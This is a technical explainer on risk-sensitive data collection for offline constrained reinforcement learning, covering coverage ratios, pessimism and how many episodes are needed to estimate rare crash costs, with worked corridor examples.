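# Risk-sensitive data collection for offline reinforcement learning with safety costs

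## What it means to learn from a fixed batch with safety costs

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make a series of decisions by acting, observing what follows and adjusting its behaviour to earn more of a numerical reward. In offline reinforcement learning, the program cannot act while it learns. It must learn how to behave only from a fixed set of recorded experience, such as a hospital's treatment files or the driving logs of a fleet of cars. Older papers call this batch reinforcement learning, and "batch" is still a common word for the record.

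Some decisions people would like to hand to such programs can injure someone. For these, researchers add a second number to the record, a safety cost, which counts harm or breaches of a safety rule. They then look for behaviour that earns reward while keeping the cost low. Whether the program can find such behaviour depends heavily on what the batch contains. Risk-sensitive data collection means taking the safety cost into account when gathering the batch.

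### States, actions and policies

The standard model of such a problem is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states (for a car, the position and speed of the car and its neighbours), a set of actions (brake, accelerate, change lane), a probability P(s′ | s, a) of landing in state s′ after taking action a in state s, and a reward r(s, a). "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 three steps from now counts as 7.29.

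A policy π gives the probability of choosing each action in each state. Running a policy produces a sequence of rewards, whose discounted sum is the return. The usual aim is to find the policy with the highest expected return, where the expectation averages over randomness in the environment and any randomness in the policy.

Many algorithms seek that policy by estimating a value function, Q(s, a), which is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) describes a recursion in which the value of an action equals its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the policy's next action. An algorithm can therefore update its estimate for one state using its estimate for the next. This is efficient, but it also allows an error in one state's estimate to spread to every state that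 leads to it.

### Why harm gets a signal of its own

A constrained Markov decision process adds a cost c(s, a) next to the reward. In the form that Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, treat as standard, the problem with a single cost reads:

maximise E[Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ)] over policies π, subject to E[Σ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ β.

The budget β is the upper limit on the policy's expected total cost. If c is 1 when a crash ends the trip and 0 otherwise, the expected total cost without discounting is the probability of a crash. A budget of β = 0.01 then allows an average of one crash per hundred trips.

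*Budgeted Reinforcement Learning in Continuous State Space* (Carrara, Laroche and colleagues, 2019) gives two reasons to keep harm separate from reward, although it would be simpler to subtract one from the other and maximise the difference. Its example is a self-driving car. The first reason is that high reward can compensate for high penalties, so driving fast enough can make up for a crash. The second is that once the company has fixed its weights for speed and crashes, it can't control which trade-off between them the best policy makes.

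To illustrate the second point with invented numbers, suppose fast driving earns a reward of 10 per trip with 0.1 crashes on average, and careful driving earns 6 with 0.01. With a weight w on crashes, fast driving scores 10 − 0.1w and careful driving scores 6 − 0.01w, so fast driving scores higher when w is below about 44 and careful driving scores higher above that. Now set a budget of β = 0.05 crashes per trip on average. The best policy within this budget is to drive fast on four trips in nine, for an average reward of about 7.8. No choice of w singles out this policy, because even at the tipping point all mixtures of the two styles tie, including always driving fast, which exceeds the budget.

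The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) gives the general argument. For any fixed weights, the problem becomes an ordinary Markov decision process, which always has a best policy that never randomises. A constrained problem may have only randomised solutions. So even under the ideal weights, many policies tie for best, and a lot of them violate the constraint. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) reaches the same conclusion with a patrol task. An agent must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the rest as possible at a spot between them. Tossing a fair coin at every step solves the task. A weighting that favours one region sends the agent there and never to the other, while equal weights on all three places give every policy the same score, including one that stays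 in a single region forever.

The blog post acknowledges that in applications such as autonomous driving, a policy that makes random choices is hard to justify to anyone who asks for an explanation. A designer who requires a deterministic policy can still use a budget, but in the car example would have to accept careful driving and a reward of 6. Checking whether any deterministic policy meets the constraints is also NP-hard, so no known method stays fast as problems grow.

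Many algorithms for the constrained problem, as Kushwaha and colleagues describe, still use a weight on cost but adjust it during learning. The weight rises while the policy's expected cost exceeds β and falls when that cost is below β. The designer chooses β, which has a meaning outside the algorithm, and the algorithm sets the weight. This adjustment requires an estimate of the current policy's expected cost, which an offline learner can compute only from the batch.

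In the basic formulation, the designer must also fix the budget β before training. Carrara and colleagues use a variant, the budgeted Markov decision process, in which the policy takes β as an input, so an operator can change the budget after training.

### Learning from someone else's behaviour

Each entry in the batch is a transition: a state, the action taken there, the reward, the cost and the next state. The logging policy, often called the "behaviour policy" in the literature, is whoever or whatever chose those actions. In Levine and colleagues' health-care example, the patient's symptoms and test results stand in for the state, the treatments are the actions, and physicians supply the logging policy. Trial and error is ruled out there because nobody would let a half-trained program experiment on patients. For a sales chatbot, it is impractical because training needs a great many trials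 and each one takes up a live person's time.

The logging policy determines which states appear in the batch and which actions appear in those states. If physicians never give frail patients a high dose, the files hold no outcome for that combination. Yet to improve on the physicians, a learner has to depart from what they did somewhere, so it has to answer "what if" questions about choices they did not make. Levine and colleagues regard these counterfactual queries as the core of the offline problem. The program trains on situations that the logging policy produced but has to perform in situations that its own policy produces, a mismatch usually called distributional shift.

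*Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (Fujimoto, Meger and Precup, 2018) defines extrapolation error as the error this mismatch introduces into value estimates. The problem is easiest to follow in a learner that keeps its values in a table. In the paper's analysis, training such a learner on a batch amounts to solving a substitute decision process whose transition probabilities are the frequencies in the batch. In that process, any state-action pair missing from the batch ends the episode immediately, with a reward equal to the pair's initial value in the table.

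Suppose every logged driver braked at a junction and received a reward of −1 for lost time, and the value table starts at 0. Training lowers the value of braking to −1, but the value of accelerating stays at 0 because no logged driver tried it there. The algorithm therefore selects accelerating, and the recursion carries the error back to the states leading up to the junction.

The problem is worse in one respect for safety costs. These costs are usually nonnegative, so a cost table initialised to zero starts with the lowest possible estimate, and an action that no driver took appears harmless. Having too little data can have the same effect. If a manoeuvre causes a crash once in a hundred attempts and the batch contains only three attempts, none of which caused a crash, its crash probability in the substitute process is zero.

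Large problems need a neural network in place of the table. The network estimates values for state-action pairs missing from the batch by generalising from similar pairs, but Fujimoto and colleagues note that its estimates can be arbitrarily bad when the batch holds nothing similar. The errors may fall in either direction, but choosing the action with the highest estimate favours actions whose values are overestimated. An online learner corrects an overestimate when it takes the action and sees the disappointing result, but an offline learner cannot try the action. Giving more weight to the relevant transitions does not solve the problem either because, as *Frictional Q-Learning* (2025) points out, reweighting cannot reconstruct missing pairs.

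One common remedy is pessimism, which means assuming low reward or high cost wherever the batch gives little evidence. *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a version that learns a value function strictly below the true one. For a safety cost, the equivalent is an estimate above the true cost.

### What "risk" refers to

"Risk" has several meanings in this literature, and a method that handles one may not address the others. Carrara and colleagues define risk as the expected total cost and control it by keeping it within a budget β. Because an expectation averages over runs, it can hide occasional large costs. For example, one policy might incur a cost of 1 on every trip, while another incurs no cost on nine trips out of ten and a cost of 10 on the other. Both average 1, so both satisfy a budget of β = 1.

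Conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average outcome over the worst fraction τ of cases, distinguishes them. At τ = 0.1, the steady policy has a CVaR of 1 and the erratic one a CVaR of 10. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Rigter, 2022) uses a two-step example to show that the result also depends on whether one applies CVaR to complete runs or at each step. The example has four equally likely endings, and the worst two cost 2 and 4, so the CVaR of complete runs at τ = 0.5 is 3. Assuming the worse half of the possible transitions at each step gives 4 instead. The step-by-step version is more conservative and harder to interpret, but its evaluation of an action stays consistent over time.

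Other rules are stricter than either. Kushwaha and colleagues list constraints that must hold at every time step, such as a torque limit on a robot arm, where one breach can ruin the hardware. In *Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Wang and Zhang (2026) object that a limit on expected cumulative cost does not directly guarantee safety throughout a trajectory, and they set the permitted cost to zero. Since their costs cannot be negative, an average of zero rules out violations on every run with nonzero probability.

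All of these measures describe chance in the world, and one could compute them exactly if the transition probabilities were known. Rigter separates aleatoric uncertainty, the variability that remains even with a perfect model, from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from not knowing the model and which more data can reduce. Suppose a fleet has crossed one junction 100,000 times with 100 collisions. The outcome of the next crossing is still uncertain, but the collision rate is well known, so a budget or a CVaR limit can deal with the risk. At a second junction that the fleet has never crossed, the chance of a collision might be zero or one in ten. A budget is of little help there, because nobody has a cost estimate to compare with it. A pessimistic algorithm would avoid the second junction, perhaps needlessly, whereas a few well-chosen recordings could show whether it needs to.

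The phrase "risk-sensitive collection" draws on both ideas. Risk-neutral collection explores for reward and ignores cost, whereas risk-sensitive collection takes cost into account while exploring, for example by acting under many different cost budgets so that the batch includes both cautious and bold behaviour. The cost signal concerns chance in the world, while varying the behaviour is meant to reduce the eventual learner's uncertainty.

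### The question for whoever gathers the data

Levine and colleagues mention the contents of the dataset only briefly. An offline algorithm cannot explore, so it cannot make up for data that leave out the high-reward regions, and they therefore assume adequate coverage. This is sensible for people who design algorithms, but people who can still decide what to record, or who must judge whether an existing log is good enough, need to make sure the assumption holds.

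A batch can lack evidence about safe behaviour or about dangerous behaviour. Logs from drivers who always hurry may document a dangerous route in detail, crashes included, but contain almost nothing about the slow route beside it, so the learner has no evidence that a safe alternative exists or what it would earn. Logs from drivers who are always careful contain no crashes, so the learner can't distinguish dangerous manoeuvres from those that careful drivers merely had no reason to try. Theorists measure the shortfall with a coverage ratio (in most papers, "concentrability"), which is how much more often a policy visits a state-action pair than the batch does, taken at the pair where this ratio is largest. More hours of the same driving would fill neither gap, so the question is which state-action pairs the batch must contain for the policy learned from it to be safe.

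## Deciding which regions the batch must contain

A vehicle fleet cannot record every manoeuvre at every junction, and no hospital would try every dose on every patient, so whoever plans the batch has to choose which regions to include. The right choice depends on the policy the designer hopes to learn. The coverage ratio measures how well a batch suits a given policy.

### The coverage ratio

Call the policy in question the target policy π. Its visit frequency at a state-action pair is

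μ^π(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σ γᵗ Pr(sₜ = s, aₜ = a),

where the probability is that of an agent following π from the start. Later visits count for less, as later rewards do, and the factor 1 − γ makes the frequencies of all pairs add up to 1. Let μ_D(s, a) be the frequency of the same pair in the source that produced the batch. Ko, Tewari and Hong (2025), in *Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Data Coverage*, define the coverage ratio as the maximum over all pairs:

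C^π = max μ^π(s, a) / μ_D(s, a).

The ratio cannot fall below 1, because both sets of frequencies add up to 1, and it equals 1 when the batch comes from the target policy. A ratio of 4 means that every pair the target policy visits appears in the batch at least a quarter as often as it would in a batch of the same size collected by that policy. If the target policy visits a pair that the batch lacks, the ratio is infinite. A pair that the target policy never visits does not affect the ratio, however dangerous it is.

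### Two corridors and four batches

An example with invented numbers illustrates the ratio. An agent crosses a building once per episode and chooses between two corridors. The safe corridor gives a reward of 4 and no cost. The risky corridor gives a reward of 10, but 5% of crossings end in a crash, which has a cost of 1. The budget is β = 0.01.

An agent that takes the risky corridor with probability p earns 4 + 6p on average, at an expected cost of 0.05p. The budget caps p at 0.2, so the best policy takes the risky corridor in one episode out of five, for an average reward of 5.2. Each episode has only one decision, so discounting has no effect, and this policy's visit frequencies are 0.2 for the risky corridor and 0.8 for the safe one.

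Now compare four batches of 1,000 episodes each:

| Batch | Crashes expected during recording | Coverage ratio of the best policy |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 risky | 50 | infinite |
| 1,000 safe | 0 | infinite |
| 950 safe, 50 risky | 2.5 | 4 |
| 500 safe, 500 risky | 25 | 1.6 |

In the batch with 50 risky episodes, the risky corridor makes up 5% of the data but 20% of the best policy's visits, which gives the ratio of 4. In the evenly split batch, the safe corridor has the larger ratio, 0.8 / 0.5 = 1.6, because it makes up 50% of the data but 80% of the best policy's visits.

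A lower ratio can mean more crashes. The evenly split batch has better coverage than the batch with 50 risky episodes, but recording it causes ten times as many crashes. A batch of 800 safe and 200 risky episodes would bring the ratio down to 1 with ten expected crashes, which exactly meets the budget of 0.01 per episode.

The ratio also doesn't account for how hard it is to learn about each pair. The 1.6 comes from the safe corridor, where 500 uneventful crossings are probably plenty. Someone worried about the crash rate would rather have 500 risky episodes than 200, even though having 500 makes the ratio worse.

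### Covering every policy or one good policy

Theorists have used the ratio in two kinds of assumption. All-policy coverage limits C^π for every policy the learner might consider, while single-policy coverage limits it for one target policy, usually the optimal one. *Optimal Conservative Offline RL with General Function Approximation via Augmented Lagrangian* (Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) describes the single-policy assumption as much weaker and notes that earlier work commonly relied on the all-policy one.

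The difference matters for safety. If the learner may consider any policy, all-policy coverage requires a driving log to include steering into oncoming traffic. In the corridor example, it requires covering the policy that always takes the risky corridor. For the batch with 50 risky episodes, that policy has a ratio of 1 / 0.05 = 20. The amount of data the guarantees below call for grows with the square of the ratio, so a ratio of 20 calls for 25 times as much data as a ratio of 4.

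Covering the best policy is not enough by itself. As *A Tutorial* (2025) points out, a learner can still deviate from a well-covered optimal policy and do worse. Pessimism is what makes single-policy coverage sufficient. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) demonstrates this on a problem with a single decision and several options. For each option a, the batch yields an interval from R⁻(a) to R⁺(a) that contains the true average reward R(a) with high probability. A pessimistic learner picks the option â with the highest lower end. If a* is the truly best option, then

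R(â) ≥ R⁻(â) ≥ R⁻(a*),

so the learner loses at most R(a*) − R⁻(a*) by its choice. Only the uncertainty about the best option appears in this bound. An option with no data has a very wide interval and a very low lower end, so it doesn't get picked. A learner that goes by its single best guess for each option has no such protection, because one badly overestimated option anywhere is enough to mislead it.

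The same reasoning applies to costs, using the upper end of the interval instead of the lower. Suppose a learner accepts a policy only when the upper end of its cost interval is within β. Whenever the interval is correct, the true cost is also within β, even if the batch contains no hazards. But the learner may reject policies whose true cost is within β. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the corresponding drawback for rewards, where a pessimistic policy avoids thinly covered regions even if their true value is high.

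### What the theorems guarantee under a budget

A budget makes single-policy coverage harder to rely on. Algorithms that adjust a weight on cost during training have to estimate the current policy's cost from the batch, which may barely cover that policy. Early in training on the batch with 50 risky episodes, an algorithm with a low weight on cost will try a policy that always takes the risky corridor. If those 50 episodes happen to contain no crash, the estimated cost is zero and the weight stays low. Ko and colleagues identify these intermediate policies as the reason constrained methods have tended to need strong coverage. *A Primal-Dual-Critic Algorithm for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023), for example, assumes a limit on the ratio for candidate policies.

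Ko and colleagues avoid this problem by searching over visit frequencies, expressed as weights on the logged transitions, w = μ^π / μ_D. In the batch with 50 risky episodes, the best policy corresponds to a weight of 4 on each risky episode and about 0.84 on each safe one. Its expected cost is a weighted average over the log, which is the fraction of risky episodes times their weight times their crash rate, or 0.05 × 4 × 0.05 = 0.01. The method caps the weights at C*, an upper limit on the optimal policy's coverage ratio. A cap of 4 rules out always taking the risky corridor, which would require weights of 20.

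Their theorem guarantees that, with high probability, the learned policy's average reward per step is at most ε below that of the best policy within the budget, and its average cost per step exceeds the budget by at most ε. (The paper's constraints require rewards to stay above a threshold, and a cost c between 0 and 1 can be converted into such a reward as 1 − c.) Apart from logarithmic factors, ε is proportional to C*/√n, where n is the number of transitions, so halving ε takes four times as much data.

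Several assumptions stand behind this result:

- Some policy satisfies the constraint with room to spare, by a margin φ. This is Slater's condition, which is standard in constrained optimisation.
- The learner knows an upper limit C* on the optimal policy's coverage ratio, although nobody knows the optimal policy in advance.
- The family of weights that the algorithm searches includes the optimal policy's weights.
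- The family of value functions includes the right ones for every candidate policy, not only the optimal one.

The last assumption is strong because the model must be able to represent the values of every policy, even though the data need to cover only one. Ko and colleagues give a five-state example in which a weaker condition fails. The model can represent the optimal policy, its visit frequencies and the optimal value functions, but the search can still settle on a policy that earns no reward. They leave open whether an intermediate condition would be enough.

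Their experiments don't test the method on batches with poor coverage. The batches come from a public benchmark whose makers trained several safe policies under different cost thresholds and merged the results, so they already contain a range of cautious and bold behaviour. The method stayed within the cost limit on all eight tasks, with an average normalised reward of 0.30. Imitating the safe trajectories achieved 0.52 and also stayed within the limit on average.

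An earlier paper proves a similar guarantee for a narrower class of problems. Hong and Tewari (2024), in *A Primal-Dual Algorithm for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Linear MDPs*, assume that transition probabilities and rewards are linear in d known features of each state-action pair. Value functions are then linear in the same features, so the troublesome assumption about representing them takes care of itself. The required number of transitions grows, up to logarithms, as

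(C*)² d³ / ((1 − γ)² φ² ε²).

Safety costs cannot be negative, so the margin φ by which a policy beats the budget cannot exceed the budget itself. In the corridor example, φ is at most 0.01. Guaranteeing an overshoot of no more than 0.001 then makes the factor 1/(φ²ε²) alone at least ten billion. The bound has to hold for the worst problem in a large class, so this is not an estimate of how many episodes two corridors need. The bound is better evidence about which policies a batch should cover than about how large the batch should be.

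Both guarantees permit a small overshoot, but Hong and Tewari also show how to meet the constraint exactly by training against a slightly tighter threshold. The batch must then cover both the optimal policy for the real threshold and the optimal policy for a threshold tightened by φ, so exact compliance requires additional data on more careful behaviour. In the corridor example, with φ at its maximum of 0.01, the optimal policy for the tightened threshold never enters the risky corridor.

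The constrained theorem of Ko and colleagues also applies only when the batch covers an optimal policy. Without a budget, their method can compete with any well-covered policy, so a batch that misses the optimum still yields a policy about as good as the best one it covers. The constrained proof limits the violation by comparing the learned policy's reward with the true optimum. If a second-best policy replaces the optimum in that comparison, the reward gap between the two remains in the bound and allows additional cost. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to the all-safe batch, even though that batch thoroughly covers a policy that meets the budget.

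### A missing safe route and missing danger

The all-risky and all-safe batches both have an infinite ratio, but what they lack is different, and so is the remedy.

The all-risky batch contains no safe alternative, so any policy that keeps to what the batch contains takes the risky corridor every time. Its expected cost is 0.05, five times the budget. The batch already includes about 50 crashes, and another thousand risky episodes would only make the 5% estimate more precise. In the 2019 corridor experiment by Carrara and colleagues, the reward-seeking batch likewise covered the risky corridor but not the safe one.

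Pessimism doesn't help with this gap and may make it worse. A learner that assumes the maximum cost of 1 for the unrecorded corridor will prefer a known 5% chance of a crash. A learner whose cost estimates start at zero might try the safe corridor, but only by luck, because it would treat an unrecorded staircase the same way. The designer can still tell before deployment that the all-risky batch supports no acceptable policy, because the estimated cost of everything in it exceeds the budget.

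With the all-safe batch, a pessimistic learner stays in the safe corridor, where it incurs no cost and earns a reward of 4, which is 1.2 less than the best policy earns. A learner that extrapolates is much worse off, because every cost in its batch is zero and it has no reason to predict a different cost for the risky corridor. If it also guesses a high reward there, it takes that corridor every time, at a true cost of 0.05.

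So the two gaps can lead to the same crash rate for opposite reasons, and someone who saw only the deployed agent could not tell which gap was to blame. That matters because adding data from more careful driving fixes the all-risky batch but not the all-safe one. With the all-safe batch, there is also no warning, because the extrapolating learner's own estimates put its policy well within the budget.

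Real logs are usually less extreme. *FAWAC* (2024) describes a "tempting" dataset as one with mostly high-reward trajectories that violate the constraint. *OASIS* (2024) contrasts this with a "conservative" dataset. A learner behaves unsafely if it stays close to tempting data and loses reward if it stays close to conservative data. Both kinds are reportedly common because an optimal policy is rarely available to collect the data.

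The word "mostly" matters because the method *FAWAC* proposes for tempting data needs some safer actions in the batch. It leaves reward out of the update and imitates logged actions, with more weight on those whose safety cost is below the policy's average. If a tenth of the episodes used the safe corridor, the method could favour those episodes' actions. In the all-risky batch every action is the same, so the weights are equal and the learner copies the risky behaviour.

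### Whether the batch must contain danger

The theory does not generally require a batch to contain hazardous regions for the learner to avoid them. Single-policy coverage requires data on a good policy within the budget, and hazards away from that policy's path do not affect its coverage ratio. If β were zero, the best policy would always take the safe corridor, and the all-safe batch would cover it with a ratio of exactly 1. The same is true at β = 0.01 if the designer allows only deterministic policies.

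*Safe-Support Q-Learning* (2026) includes a method built on this idea. It fits a model of the actions in a dataset with no visits to unsafe states, then uses that model to restrict the policy it trains. The method therefore needs no unsafe experience to learn from, but the restriction does not strictly guarantee safety. The fitted model may give some probability to behaviour outside the safe data, and the paper acknowledges that a policy that simply followed the model could reach an unsafe state.

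The batch sometimes does need dangerous data, most plainly when the best policy itself takes a risk. At β = 0.01, the best policy uses the risky corridor in a fifth of its episodes. Without data on that corridor, a careful learner can only reach a reward of 4 instead of 5.2, though it is no less safe. It is up to the people responsible whether the extra 1.2 is worth some crashes during recording, and they may reasonably decide that it isn't.

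The visit frequency μ^π also counts states that the policy reaches by accident. Suppose a slippery floor sends the agent from the safe corridor into the risky one in 2% of crossings. No available action avoids the slip, so the batch must include data from the risky corridor even if the target policy always chooses the safe one. Pessimism can't replace this data. If the learner assumes a cost of 1 after every slip, the safe corridor appears to cost 0.02, which is twice the budget, and no policy looks acceptable.

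A careful operator's log would normally contain such slips at their natural rate, roughly 20 in 1,000 crossings. If someone cleans up the log by deleting every episode with an incident, the ratio becomes infinite. The same problem can arise when the operator always brakes after a slip but the target policy would steer, because the batch then contains the state without the action. Infeasible states are easy to overlook because the transitions leading into them may carry no recorded cost. These states break no rule yet, but every course of action from them soon will.

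Changing budgets create a further need. If an operator will adjust β after training, the batch has to cover the best policy for each budget in the range:

| Budget β | Share of risky episodes under the best policy | Ratio, 950 safe and 50 risky | Ratio, 500 safe and 500 risky |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1.05 | 2 |
| 0.01 | 20% | 4 | 1.6 |
| 0.03 | 60% | 12 | 1.2 |
| 0.05 | 100% | 20 | 2 |

The batch with 50 risky episodes suits a cautious operator but becomes steadily worse as the budget rises. The evenly split batch never has a ratio above 2. This supports recording under many budgets when the final one is undecided, but the argument is much weaker when the operator has already chosen a strict limit.

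Finally, the learner may not be pessimistic. An algorithm that acts on its best estimates without penalizing uncertainty, or that has to estimate the safety cost of every policy it tries during training, needs data showing that each hazard it might otherwise choose is dangerous. This again requires close to all-policy coverage, so the batch must include the harm those policies cause. Where there is a choice, changing the algorithm seems far better than collecting data on crashes.

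Even then, a good ratio describes only the proportions of the data, not the amount. A batch of ten episodes split evenly between the corridors comes from a source with the same ratio, 1.6, as the batch of 1,000, but there is a 77% chance that none of its five risky crossings ends in a crash.

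## Estimating how many episodes rare costs require

Suppose each visit to a state-action pair causes a crash with probability p, independently of the other visits. One visit passes without a crash with probability 1 − p, so the chance of seeing no crash in n visits is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

If the crash probability per visit is p = 0.05, as in the risky corridor, the chance that 50 visits record no crash is 0.95⁵⁰, or 7.7%. A 95% chance of recording at least one crash requires 59 visits, the smallest n for which 0.95ⁿ is at most 0.05. For small p, the required number is close to 3/p, so a crash probability of one in a thousand requires about 3,000 visits.

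These figures count visits to the dangerous region. If only 5% of episodes enter it, the chance of a crash per episode is 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, and the collector needs about 1,200 episodes for the same 95% chance of seeing at least one crash.

A clean record is weak evidence of safety. By the same formula, 50 visits without a crash are still compatible with a crash probability of 5.8% at the 95% level. Supporting a limit of 0.01 per visit takes 299 visits without a crash, and a manoeuvre with a true crash probability of 0.005, half that limit, has only a 22% chance of achieving this.

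Independence is a strong assumption. Suppose crashes happen only when the floor is wet, which is one day in ten, and half of all wet crossings end in a crash. The average crash rate is still 5%. But if the collector records all 59 visits on one day, there is a 90% chance that the day is dry and the batch contains no crash, whereas the formula gives about 5%. The formula would be correct again if the collector recorded one visit on each of 59 days and the weather varied independently from day to day.

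### Measuring the rate takes longer than noticing it

One crash in 59 visits shows that a region is dangerous but says little about how dangerous. The natural estimate of p is the number of crashes divided by the number of visits. Its standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), which as a fraction of p is

√((1 − p)/(np)).

Setting this to 20% gives n = 25(1 − p)/p.

| Crash probability p | Visits for a 95% chance of one crash | Visits for a 20% relative standard error | Crashes expected in those visits |
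|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 59 | 475 | 24 |
| 0.01 | 299 | 2,475 | 25 |
| 0.001 | 2,995 | 24,975 | 25 |

The last column barely changes because the relative precision depends almost entirely on how many crashes the batch contains. About 25 crashes give a standard error of 20%, and about 100 give 10%. Measuring a rarer hazard takes more visits but just as many crashes, which is a problem when the data must be collected in the real world.

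At p = 0.05, a 20% error still leaves a 95% interval of roughly 3% to 7%. That is precise enough if the designer can tolerate a rate of 10%, but not if the limit is 6%. The collector should therefore choose the precision based on how close the rate might be to the limit, and a rough estimate may be enough.

If 5% of episodes enter the region, collecting 475 visits takes 9,500 episodes. Collecting the 24,975 visits needed for the rarest hazard in the table takes about half a million episodes.

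### When the region is hard to reach

The collector could reduce these totals by deliberately entering the region more often, if they know how to reach it. In *The Curse of Passive Data Collection in Batch Reinforcement Learning*, Xiao, Lee and colleagues (2021) analyze the case where nobody knows how to reach it and the logging policy must be fixed before recording starts. They consider this restriction realistic in healthcare or autonomous driving, where stakeholders may have to approve the policy first.

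Their hard case is a combination lock: a corridor with ten locked doors in a row and four keys at each door. The right key leads to the next door, and the other three end the episode with no reward. A random reward lies behind the tenth door, and its average is positive in one version of the corridor and negative in the other. The two versions are otherwise identical, so only episodes that reach the reward help the learner decide whether to go through the tenth door.

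A logging policy that picks keys at random opens all ten doors with probability (1/4)¹⁰, or about once in a million episodes. It takes about 3.1 million episodes to have a 95% chance of getting past the last door at least once. If the chance of a crash there is 5%, estimating it with a relative standard error of 20% takes about 500 million episodes.

In general, let S be the number of states, A the number of actions and H the number of steps per episode. Xiao and colleagues prove that a learner with such a batch can need a number of episodes on the order of

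A^min(S−1, H) · ln(1/δ) / ε²

to come within ε of the best policy with probability 1 − δ. The corridor has eleven states (ten doors and the dead end) and ten steps, which gives 4¹⁰. The number of states limits the exponent because a policy needs only one right action per state, however often an episode returns there. If the objective is the long-run average reward, no number of episodes is enough in the worst case.

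No logging policy does better than choosing keys uniformly at random, since in an unknown building the right key may always be the one that the policy uses least. A policy that uses one key 70% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time could need ten billion episodes to open all the doors once. Starting from a near-optimal logging policy, such as that of expert drivers, doesn't avoid the problem either, because halving its remaining gap to the best policy can still take exponentially many episodes.

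Xiao and colleagues also don't expect pessimism to give a learner a major advantage in the worst case. They prove upper bounds close to the lower bound both for a pessimistic learner and for one that treats the recorded frequencies as the true probabilities.

The theorem concerns the reward a learner may lose, not the harm it may cause. A policy that never enters the corridor is safe from whatever is behind the last door. The theorem is also a worst-case result. On most roads, a driver can recover from a wrong turn, and several routes may lead to the same junction. Finally, the theorem assumes that the collector knows nothing about the environment in advance, but a test driver who knows the way to a dangerous junction can drive straight there.

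An adaptive collector avoids needing exponentially many episodes because it can change its behaviour after each one. If a key fails at the first door, it tries a different key in the next episode. It fails at most three times per door, so it gets through all ten doors after at most 30 failed episodes. It can then return in every episode, so 475 visits bring the total to about 505 episodes instead of 500 million.

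Real environments add randomness, but Xiao and colleagues point to "reward-free exploration" algorithms that achieve good coverage with a number of samples that grows only polynomially. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* explains that a standard way to explore adaptively is to inflate the estimated value of whatever the agent has rarely tried, which is the reverse of pessimism.

When each logging policy needs approval, collecting data in rounds is a compromise. In the corridor, about 3,070 episodes with random keys give a 95% chance of getting past the fifth door. A second policy can then use the five known keys and choose randomly afterwards, and another 3,070 episodes give the same chance of getting past the tenth. With two rounds, the number of episodes still grows exponentially with the number of doors, but it scales with 4⁵ instead of 4¹⁰. A little over 6,000 episodes is feasible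 in many settings where three million is not.

How attractive these options are depends on what happens when an episode fails. Thirty failures do little harm if each one sends a robot back to its starting position, but a great deal if each one is a collision.

### The price of tail objectives

These counts are all for an average cost. Estimating CVaR, the average over the worst fraction τ of cases, takes more data because most of the batch falls outside that fraction. With τ = 0.05, only about 50 of 1,000 episodes belong to the tail. The other 950 help to show where the tail begins, but how well they went doesn't otherwise affect the CVaR. Getting 1,000 tail episodes takes about 20,000 episodes in all, which suggests that the data requirement should grow as 1/τ.

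Wang, Kallus and Sun (2023) prove in *Near-Minimax-Optimal Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with CVaR* that it grows at least that fast, using pairs of options that are hard to tell apart. Suppose τ = 0.05 and one option gives a reward of 1 in 95% of cases and fails, giving 0, in the other 5%. Its worst 5% of cases are all failures, so its CVaR is 0. A second option fails in only 4% of cases, so its worst 5% contain four failures for every success and its CVaR is 0.2. The gap in CVaR is large, but to detect it the learner has to distinguish a failure rate of 5% from one of 4%. About 3,400 trials of each option are needed for the expected difference to be twice its standard error.

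Their algorithm matches the 1/τ rate when returns vary continuously and their density meets a further condition. Otherwise, its bound for problems with several steps grows as 1/τ². Crash counts are whole numbers, so only the weaker bound applies to the CVaR of crashes. At τ = 0.05, the two rates differ by a factor of 20. Both bounds are for online learning, where the agent chooses each new episode based on the previous ones. *Provably Efficient CVaR RL in Low-rank MDPs* (Zhao, Zhan and colleagues, 2023) also assumes online access and gets a 1/τ² rate, but its bound doesn't depend on the number of states, which makes it relevant to large problems.

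Applying CVaR at every step, the more cautious version, changes the calculation. Deng, Khan and Zou (2025), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Iterated CVaR Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model*, assume a simulator that can produce an outcome for any state-action pair on request. They prove that SA/((1 − γ)⁴τ²ε²) samples are enough, up to constants and logarithms, and that some problems need at least

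(1 − γτ)SA / ((1 − γ)⁴τε²).

An ordinary average objective requires SA/((1 − γ)³ε²) samples, ignoring constants. With γ = 0.9 and τ = 0.05, the per-step objective therefore requires between 190 and 4,000 times as many. No extra samples are needed when τ is at least γ, but at γ = 0.9 that means averaging over at least the worst 90% of outcomes, which is too broad for a safety objective.

The problem becomes easier in one respect once τ is no larger than p_min, the smallest nonzero probability of any transition. The per-step CVaR is then just the worst possible outcome, so the learner only has to observe that outcome once, without estimating its probability. Deng and colleagues show that this takes on the order of SA/p_min samples, whatever the value of ε. This is the missed-event formula applied to every state-action pair at once. With 100 pairs and a worst outcome of probability 0.05 at each,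 the learner needs about 150 samples per pair for a 95% chance of observing every worst outcome, compared with 59 for a single pair.

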